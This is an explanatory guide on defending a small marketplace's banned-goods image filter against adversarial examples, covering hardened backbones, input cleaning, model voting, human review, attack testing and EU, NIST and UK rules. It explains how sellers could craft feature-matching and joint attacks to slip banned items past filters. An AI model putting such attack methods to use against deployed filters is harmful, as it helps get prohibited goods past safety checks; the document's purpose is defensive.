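Hardened image classifiers have withstood somewhat larger changes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, allowed a white-box attacker 4 steps of change. The attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on every picture, but fooled four hardened classifiers on only 14.2% to 42.0% of pictures. It used only ten rounds of adjustments, so an attack with more rounds might succeed more often.

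A backbone mostly keeps its robustness if the user freezes it and trains only a new head. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that backbones that held up well on ImageNet usually did so on new tasks too. For one of them, MoCo v3, attacks computed for each picture caused a 54% drop in performance on ImageNet and a 56% drop with a new head. Universal patterns caused drops of 36% and 43%. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), hardened backbones took the top eight places in a ranking of models with only the head retrained. Those heads were also trained adversarially, which takes much less computation than hardening a backbone.

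Full fine-tuning on ordinary pictures is riskier, because the decline in robustness seen during long training could undo the publisher's work. The user would have to repeat the adversarial training on their own pictures, which may work poorly if the backbone was not robust to begin with. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by varying the attack budget during training. Hardening a backbone can also seriously reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. With Gen-AF, a method for hardening public backbones, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 35.58% to 62.28%, but accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 81.99% to 68.69%, according to *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*. If the marketplace receives 200 listings a day, such a drop would mean about 27 more wrong decisions daily.

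### Altering each upload

An attack depends on precise pixel values, so a site can try to disrupt it by changing the picture before classifying it. In 2018, Wang and colleagues classified each picture three times, randomly deleting some of its pixels each time. The program used the majority answer, or picked one at random if all three differed. On faces, deleting about 40% of the pixels cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 30.3%, but it also cut the model's accuracy to 91.4%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time.

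A beginner could add random pixel deletion to a running system in a few lines of code, but it makes the model too inaccurate for some tasks. On iris images, deleting only 2% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 51.93%, and targeted attacks still succeeded 55.5% of the time. The researchers also pointed out that attackers can include the same random deletion in their own program.

To do this, the attacker repeats the random step K times for each adjustment of the picture and follows the average loss:

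J(x′) = (1/K) · Σ L(F(x′; ω_k), y)

Here ω_k is the k-th random choice, such as which pixels to delete. For an untargeted attack, the program makes J as large as possible. The result works for most random choices, so it will probably work for the one the site makes later.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues used this method, with K = 5, against eight ways of cleaning pictures, including blurring, heavy JPEG compression and diffusion models, which cover the attack with noise and then redraw the picture. The attacker worked with a ninth cleaner and never saw the one in use. With a budget of 4, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, so switching randomly between cleaners is unlikely to help much. The attacker did have the whole classifier behind the cleaner. The seller doesn't, but if the backbone is frozen, the seller is missing only the head.

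*Dithering Defense* suggests another kind of cleaning for systems whose backbone the user cannot harden, such as PaliGemma, where hardening the image backbone would mean retraining the entire model. Dithering rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding error over its neighbours. It was not among the eight cleaners, but an owner would want to know how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

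### Asking several models

Combining several models' predictions by vote helps when the models make different mistakes. Three heads on the same frozen backbone receive the same features, so a picture that matches a teapot's features will fool all of them, which is why the models need separately trained backbones.

Separate training helps most against small changes to an image. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed attacks on one ordinary classifier and tried them on three others. With a change budget of 4, the simplest attack fooled the others 2.8% of the time, and the best of seven attacks fooled them 14.3% of the time. With a budget of 16, the best attack's rate rose to 71.9%. The researchers think large changes damage the picture enough to confuse many models, even if the models share no particular weakness.

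The voting rule matters as much as the models. Suppose that the seller prepares a picture on one of three models and is certain to fool it. The picture then fools each of the other two with probability p, independently. A majority vote fails if at least one of them is fooled, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)²

If the site accepts a listing only when all three models accept it, the probability falls to p². For transfer rates of 10% and 56%, roughly the extremes in the synthetic-image detector study, this gives:

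| Chance of fooling each other model | Majority vote fails | Unanimous vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 56% | 81% | 31% |

The unanimous rule is safer but delays more honest sellers. If each model wrongly rejects 5% of permitted goods and their mistakes are independent, at least one of three models will reject about 14% of permitted goods, compared with just under 10% for two models.

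Combining different models may help a developer even without hardening them. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* combines two hardened public backbones with a third network trained only on the user's ordinary pictures, and gives more weight to whichever is more confident. In a test on ten kinds of animals, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 35.46% with one backbone to 74.71% with the combination. Without any hardening, the combination reached 59.40%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also rose, from 85.01% to 91.66%. In these tests, the attacker had prepared the pictures using only one of the backbones.

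Wu and colleagues tried to get different voters from a single backbone. They built a small classifier for every pair of classes, such as person A and person B, and deleted the parts of the network hardly used for pictures of those two people. When a picture arrives, the ordinary model names a class, say A. Five classifiers chosen at random from the pairs that include A then check the answer, and the system rejects the picture if any of them gives a different one. On faces, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 91.6%, but the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.5% to 6.1% and that of untargeted attacks from 99.8% to 8.5%. Building the classifiers took 36 minutes, and checking a picture took about 2.1 seconds instead of 0.5.

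This is one of the few defences that worked well against untargeted attacks, but it would not suit the marketplace. With 83 people there are 3,403 possible pairs, 82 of which include any given person. The marketplace has only two classes, "allowed" and "banned", which make a single pair, so there would be only one checker and no random choice.

The defence also worked less well when attackers knew more about it. When they knew the method but not how much of each network the developer had deleted, the success rate of untargeted attacks rose to 40.0%. When they could build the same pruned models, untargeted attacks succeeded 80.1% of the time and targeted attacks 26.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the system stays robust even if the attacker knows the defence, but their untargeted results contradict this.

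Voting between separate backbones has a similar weakness. An attacker who knows the two backbones g₁ and g₂ can match the features of both at once:

minimise D(g₁(x′), g₁(x_t)) + D(g₂(x′), g₂(x_t)) subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

Wang and colleagues, who proposed a vote in 2018 but did not test it, raised this objection themselves. Researchers had already used a joint attack to break a group of models they fully knew. Liu and colleagues' combined attack on CLIP and DenseCLIP, described above, shows that one picture can severely damage two related models. Matching two backbones within one budget should still be harder than matching one, particularly if the two rely on different details.

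### Hiding scores, limiting uploads and keeping the backbone secret

A public website should return only "accepted" or "rejected". Numerical scores let a seller run the 2018 test for identifying a frozen backbone, and they guide attacks such as Square Attack. Hiding the scores takes a few minutes and does not reduce accuracy.

Limiting uploads also hampers attackers who learn by trial and error. But it does little against a picture that the seller has prepared offline using the public backbone, because feature matching needs only one upload.

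A limit on attempts is more useful when the seller is unsure which backbone the model uses. In the earlier example, where each picture had a 9% chance of success, cutting the attempts from ten to three would lower the chance of at least one success from 61% to 25%. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier work that found it almost impossible to predict whether a given adversarial example will fool a model the attacker cannot test. Each upload is therefore a risk for the seller, especially if several rejections lead to a suspension. A seller can open new accounts, so the site should also compare pictures across accounts. Shrinking each upload to a tiny grey copy and comparing it with earlier rejected pictures would catch a knife photo resubmitted with slightly different pixels, but not a seller who never uploaded the original.

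Keeping the backbone secret works only until someone identifies it. A seller can guess it or learn it from a job advert, a conference talk or a former contractor. Changing the backbone makes it secret again, but the developer then has to retrain the head and retest the filter. The marketplace should avoid announcing its backbone, but it should choose its other defences as if every seller knew it.

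### People looking at pictures

A well-hidden attack leaves the knife plainly visible, so a moderator who looks at the photo will still see a knife.

A small site can't have staff examine every picture carefully, so it has to choose which ones to review. It could pick those for which the filter's scores for different labels are close. This might catch the attack studied by Arakelyan and colleagues, which pushes a picture's features away from the original's, because they found that it tends to make models less certain. The rule would be much less useful against feature matching, because a picture of a knife altered to have a teapot's features also gets scores like a teapot's. The site therefore also needs to review some pictures regardless of the filter's confidence.

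Random checks are the simplest option. Suppose a moderator looks at 10% of accepted listings and recognises every knife. A seller who posts seven altered photos has a 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, chance of being caught at least once. For 20 photos, the chance is 88%. This makes a regular trade in knives difficult, but a single sale will usually get through. If moderators also review every new seller's first few listings before they go online, suspended sellers will find it harder to start again under a new account.

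The site can also search each listing's text for suspicious words. A seller needs buyers to find the knife, so the title or description will often hint at what it is. A list of such words is easy to maintain, and changing the image doesn't affect it. Buyers' reports can reveal listings that the word list misses.

### Choosing defences for the marketplace

The effects in this table come from different tasks, attacks and budgets, so they show roughly what each defence can do but cannot be used to rank the defences.

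| Defence | Skill needed | Cost | Loss of accuracy | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long full fine-tuning | Following a tutorial | Longer training | None with enough photos, large with few | On flowers, targeted success was 1.1% and untargeted 37% |
| Feature-distance retraining | Specialist | About 2 hours in 2018 | 3 points on faces | Targeted success fell from 93% to 31%, untargeted from 100% to 91% |
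| Frozen robust backbone (FARE) | Following a tutorial | A download | 4 points on average, 19 at worst | Accuracy under a very small attack rose from 8% to 31% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning (Gen-AF) | Specialist | Several times normal training | 13 points | Accuracy under attack rose from 36% to 62% |
| Random pixel deletion | Basic programming | Three runs per picture | 7 points on faces, 36 on irises | On faces, targeted success fell to 30%, untargeted to 92% |
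| Cleaning uploads | Basic programming for blur, specialist for diffusion | Little for blur, heavy computing for diffusion | Depends on the method | An attacker prepared for cleaning succeeded 80% of the time |
| Pruned classifiers for pairs | Specialist | Checks take four times as long | 6.5 points on faces | Untargeted success fell to 9%, but was 80% with full knowledge |
| Second filter on another backbone | Following a tutorial | About twice the computing, plus reviews | More honest listings wait for review | Attacks on one detector fooled another 8% to 56% of the time |
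| Hidden scores and upload limits | Basic programming | Very little | None | No measurement; a prepared picture may need one upload |
| Secret backbone | None | None | None | Success against DINOv2 was about 9% instead of 56% |
| Human review | Training moderators | Staff time every day | None | No measurement |

The marketplace's best choice is to keep the frozen DINOv2 filter and add a second one built on FARE, with a head trained on the same 5,000 photos. The site publishes a listing automatically only if both filters accept it, and a moderator settles any disagreement. A hardened model like FARE should work well as the second filter. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues prepared attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 4, none of seven methods fooled a hardened ResNet-50 more than 2.2% of the time. But nobody has tested this pair of filters, and a seller who knows both backbones can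 attack them together. The developer should also train a head on ordinary CLIP and use it in place of FARE if FARE is much less accurate on the marketplace's photos.

The site should hide the scores, suspend automatic publication for an account after three rejections in a day, and have a moderator check new sellers' first listings and a random 10% of the rest. Suppose the site receives 200 listings a day, the DINOv2 filter accepts 95% of them, and the FARE filter rejects 8% of those. The moderator then has about 15 such disagreements to settle. Adding 20 random checks and perhaps 10 listings from new sellers makes 45 pictures, which take 15 minutes at 20 seconds each. Pictures that only the DINOv2 filter rejects would add a few more.

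The marketplace does not need random pixel deletion, elaborate cleaning or the pruned classifiers. These defences reduce accuracy or take up specialists' time, and they are much less useful once a seller prepares for them. Full fine-tuning is worth trying only if the frozen filters are not accurate enough. If the site sells many items that could be mistaken for weapons, the owner should spend any extra money on moderators' time before more complicated training.

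## Testing the finished system and keeping it up to date

The marketplace now has two filters, a rule for when their results differ, and a moderator who settles doubtful cases. Before sellers start using the system, the developer needs to measure how it handles clean photos, damaged photos, and photos deliberately altered to cause errors.

### Three measurements

For the first measurement, the developer should set aside about 500 labelled photos from sellers who don't appear in the training photos. One seller's photos often share a background, so a filter trained on some of them can do well on the rest by recognising the background. The developer should count missed banned goods and wrongly rejected permitted goods separately, because if 5% of listings are banned, a filter that accepts everything is right 95% of the time.

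The second measurement uses the same photos after ordinary damage, such as heavy compression, blur or poor light. The third is how often attacks succeed when the attacker has the public backbones but not the heads.

The first two results are weak evidence about the third, because ordinary damage changes a picture in no particular direction. In the earlier example of a score that adds up 150,528 colour values, an attacker moved the score by about 4.7. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.001, they typically move the score by about 0.012 (0.001 × 8/255 × √150,528), almost 400 times less. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also treats attacks and ordinary damage separately. It uses the term "non-adversarial robustness" for problems such as pictures that differ from those the model learned from.

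To measure attack success, the developer plays the seller:

1. Take 200 photos of different banned items that the system correctly stops.
2. Pair each photo with five photos that the system accepts.
3. Alter the banned item's photo to match the accepted photo's features in both backbones at once, and keep the closest of the five results.
4. Send the result through the upload form on a private copy of the site.
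5. Count a success if the site would publish the listing without anyone looking at it.
6. Repeat the test with random noise of the same size, to see how much of the damage comes from the attack itself.

Wang and colleagues' program took about two minutes per picture in 2018. At that speed, 1,000 pairs would take about 33 hours for one backbone, though a current graphics card should be much faster.

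The owner should decide what test results are acceptable before seeing them. NIST (2026) recommends this in a draft outline on predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). NIST also suggests measuring resilience against known types of attack, and expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses their own targets.

### Tools, and who can use them

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library that IBM started, has the widest range of ready-made attacks, including a version of feature matching. It attacks one model at a time, but the developer can wrap both backbones in a single model that outputs their two feature vectors joined end to end. Scaling the vectors to similar magnitudes before joining them keeps the attack from mostly matching the larger one. Foolbox and Torchattacks are smaller libraries with many of the same attacks.

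AutoAttack combines four strong attacks and needs little adjustment, but its standard version doesn't suit the marketplace's filter. One of its formulas divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and the filter produces only two scores. A specialist would have to select the parts that still work.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published models on standard image collections, so it helps with choosing a backbone but doesn't test a finished system. ImageNet-C is similarly useful for comparing how models handle ordinary image damage, with 15 kinds at five strengths.

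Before choosing a library, the developer should check that it has a recent release and works with the installed version of PyTorch. CleverHans, which older tutorials often recommend, has had no numbered release since 2021.

| Test | Tool | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean photos | A short script | Any developer |
| Accuracy after compression, blur or poor light | PyTorch's image functions | Any developer |
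| Feature matching with frozen public backbones | ART | A patient developer, in a few days |
| Attack with full knowledge of the system | AutoAttack or ART | Specialist |
| Attack designed around the site's defences | Custom code | Specialist |
| Printed pattern held up to a camera | Custom code | Specialist |

The developer should test only systems the marketplace owns. If another company hosts the filter, its terms may forbid even customers from attacking it, so the developer should ask first.

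### Tests that make a system look safer than it is

A weak attack makes any system look safe, and Arakelyan and colleagues' shortened version of Square Attack shows how easily a test can end up using one. The developer can catch many such mistakes by removing the limit on how much the attack may change the photo. Feature matching could then turn the knife photo into the teapot photo, which the filter accepts, so nearly every attempt should succeed. If many fail, the attack program has a fault or needs more steps. The developer can also double the number of steps. If the success rate rises noticeably, the original test was too short.

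Another mistake is to test the defences against an attacker who doesn't know about them. If the site shrinks each upload, the attack program must include that shrinking step. If the site uses two backbones, an attack that matches only one tests how well the second filter catches attacks prepared for the first, which is useful but doesn't test the system against a seller who knows about both.

The size of the image changes used in testing should depend on how people will use the system. FARE's published results are for changes of at most 1 step out of 255, because researchers need a common standard, but the seller can make any change that buyers will tolerate. The marketplace should therefore test at 4, 8 and 16 steps, and try visible tricks such as a card with "teapot" written on it.

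A score from another collection of pictures can't replace a test on the marketplace's own photos. FARE's accuracy under attack varied widely between collections, and nobody has published its score for telling flick knives from permitted kitchen knives.

### What no successes in 200 attempts means

Suppose that none of the 200 altered photos gets through. If p is the true success rate, a test like this finds no successes with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

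(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/200 = 1.5%

The attack could therefore still work up to 1.5% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 hostile uploads would put 150 banned items on sale. This marketplace gets 200 listings a day, so 10,000 is about one in seven of its yearly listings. It should expect far fewer hostile uploads than that, though a large site might not. A single success in the test would raise the upper bound to about 2.35%, or 235 items per 10,000 hostile uploads. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

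The bound applies only to the attack the developer ran, with that budget and on that kind of photo. A better attack could have any success rate. The 200 photos must also show different items. If they were ten photos each of 20 knives, attacks on photos of the same knife would tend to succeed or fail together.

A real seller can succeed more often than the average rate, even with the same attack. Suppose the attack works 30% of the time on 5% of knife photos and never on the rest, which averages 1.5%. A seller with the public backbones can alter many photos at home, measure how close each one's features come to the teapot's, and upload only the closest. If this reliably picks out the easy photos, 10,000 uploads would put about 3,000 knives on sale instead of 150.

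The developer can imitate this by ranking the 200 altered photos by how closely they match their targets and reporting the result for the 20 closest matches separately. If none of those 20 succeeded, the upper bound on the attack's success rate would be about 14%, which better reflects the risk from a careful attacker.

If the result is much worse, with 60 of the 200 photos getting through, the filters shouldn't publish listings on their own in any category where a single sale could do serious harm.

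### Keeping an inventory and hearing about flaws

Test results describe only the version of the system that was tested, so the developer should repeat the tests after any important change and at least once a year. NIST's outline warns that even minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. It suggests scanning for vulnerabilities when a system goes into use, after significant changes, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

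The developer needs an inventory to know what has changed. One page is enough for the marketplace. It lists each backbone's full name, revision and hash, the loading library and its version, the image size, the list of class names, the score at which each filter accepts a picture, and the set of photos used to train the head. It also names the parent model if the backbone is a derivative, and the person responsible for updates.

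That person needs to watch several places, because no single list covers everything. Flaws in loaders such as Keras usually appear in the project's security notices and receive a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. Free tools such as pip-audit check installed Python packages for published flaws. For model files, Hugging Face shows scan results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Nguyen and colleagues report that Protect AI's database covered 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. Weaknesses in the weights themselves mostly appear in research papers, which a web developer is unlikely to read.

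Security warnings can appear on a project's own discussion page before they reach official channels. When attackers slipped a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, users noticed that the published package differed from the source code and warned each other on the project's page. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 312,868 similar discussions from AI projects. Only 320, or about 0.1%, mentioned a CVE number.

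This figure exaggerates the gap. The researchers defined security broadly, and incompatible software was the most common problem in the 753 posts they read closely. Most of the projects also dealt with text, not images. The sample still suggests that problems with models are harder to fix than ordinary software flaws. Problems with a model's inputs or outputs came up 164 times, while the main remedies for them came up only 33 times.

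Flaws in model weights rarely get a CVE identifier, probably because the CVE system suits faults in a particular version of a program that a later version can fix. Almost every image model is vulnerable to adversarial examples to some degree, so it is unclear when this counts as a flaw in one product. Often there is no corrected version either, and an identifier assigned to the original model wouldn't automatically cover derivatives with other names. Finding no CVE entry for a backbone is therefore not evidence that it is safe.

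### Replacing a vulnerable backbone

How urgently the developer must act depends on the flaw. If the model file contained hidden code, the developer must replace the model and treat the computer that opened it as compromised. A backdoor in the weights is a reason to stop automatic publication the same day. If a paper reports a somewhat better attack on DINOv2, the developer can wait for the next planned test, unless ready-to-run code for the attack is already circulating.

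To replace a backbone, the developer would:

1. Send every listing to a moderator.
2. Choose another backbone that doesn't descend from the faulty one.
3. Train a new head on the same labelled photos.
4. Repeat all three measurements and compare them with the old results.
5. Run the new filters over listings that the old ones accepted, and have a moderator look at any they reject.
6. Update the inventory, and keep the old files offline in case somebody needs to investigate.

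Step 3 is possible only if the marketplace has kept its labelled photos and training script. Rehearsing these steps yearly on a spare computer would show whether someone other than the original developer can follow them.

### Signs of attack, and working without the model

For each upload, the site should record the account, the time, the original file, both filters' scores, the model version and any moderator's decision. These records contain customers' data, so the site should restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule.

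In the earlier example, the filters disagree on about 15 listings a day. If listings arrive independently, the daily count will usually be within about √15, or 4, of that average. More than 27 in one day would be very unusual and worth investigating, though a new kind of product is a more likely cause than an attack. Other possible signs of an attack are a run of nearly identical pictures from several accounts, or accepted listings that buyers keep reporting. A single well-prepared picture from one seller would produce none of these signs.

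The moderator's random checks help because they catch banned goods no matter how the seller got them past the filters. At 20 checks a day, the moderator sees 600 automatically published listings in a 30-day month. If all of them are permitted, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. The site publishes about 175 listings a day automatically, so at most about 26 banned items got through that month. Unlike the laboratory test, this estimate covers attacks nobody thought of, provided the moderator recognises the goods and sellers' behaviour stays much the same.

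The marketplace also needs a way to operate without the filters. At 20 seconds per picture, a moderator can check all 200 daily listings in about 67 minutes, which a small site can manage for weeks. The software must hold listings when the filters don't respond. A badly written program might treat a missing answer as approval, so the developer should switch off the filters' server and check that a new listing is held. For a camera that opens an office door, the fallback could be a key card.

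### What the law and official guidance ask for

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions must state how accurate the system is. High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve backup plans, and must resist outsiders who try to manipulate them. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and adversarial examples.

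The article sets no maximum attack success rate, so a company has to justify its own.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and some kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices. Systems in use before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't clear whether a new backbone counts as a significant change, so the owner of an older high-risk system should get legal advice before replacing its backbone.

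The skin cancer app may well be high-risk under the AI Act, though a filter for banned goods probably isn't. Under the Act, a system's provider is whoever develops it and puts it into service under their own name, even if only for their own use. These definitions appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A clinic that built a high-risk app from a public backbone would therefore have the provider's duties, and couldn't simply pass them to the backbone's publisher. A clinic that only used someone else's app would be a deployer, with lighter duties under Article 26. These include following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

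In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies and partly unfinished. Its January outline assumes that an organisation already has a full security programme, which a marketplace with one web developer lacks. The outline includes fail-safe procedures and checks on a component's origin only as headings. NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026, and its page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists no later draft. A broader guide, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is also still a draft, and NIST is reviewing public comments on it, according to the agency's *Cyber SI Profile* page.

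British guidance is easier for a small company to use. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary and comes with an implementation guide. It became the basis for a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), whose 13 principles include tracking assets, securing the supply chain, testing, installing updates and monitoring behaviour. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the government would soon align the code with this standard. Until it does, the ETSI text is the better one to follow.

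### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer can use this list without understanding neural networks, by asking the developer for each piece of evidence and checking whether it exists. If the attack test or the fallback is missing, a person should approve every listing until the developer supplies it.

| What to check | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Exposure | A written note on who controls the pictures and what they could gain from an error |
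| Origin of each backbone | The publisher's link, the revision, and a fresh download with the same hash |
| Loading | A safetensors file or weights-only mode, with remote code switched off |
| Planted behaviour | Backbones from two publishers, and a specialist's report if one error could do serious harm |
| Information given to outsiders | A test account that sees only "accepted" or "rejected" |
| Clean photos | Both error rates on about 500 photos from sellers outside the training data |
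| Damaged photos | The same rates after compression, blur and poor light |
| Attack test | Attempts, successes, upper bound, budget, and what the attacker knew |
| Strength of the attack | Nearly every attempt succeeds when the budget has no limit |
| Acceptable results | Limits that the owner wrote down before the tests |
| Inventory | One page that matches the files and versions on the server |
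| Security notices | A named person, and the date of their last check |
| Replacement | The date of a rehearsal, and how long it took |
| Fallback | A listing that waits for a moderator while the filters are off |
| Monitoring | Last month's random checks and filter disagreements |
| Legal duties | A dated note on whether the system is high-risk, with reasons |
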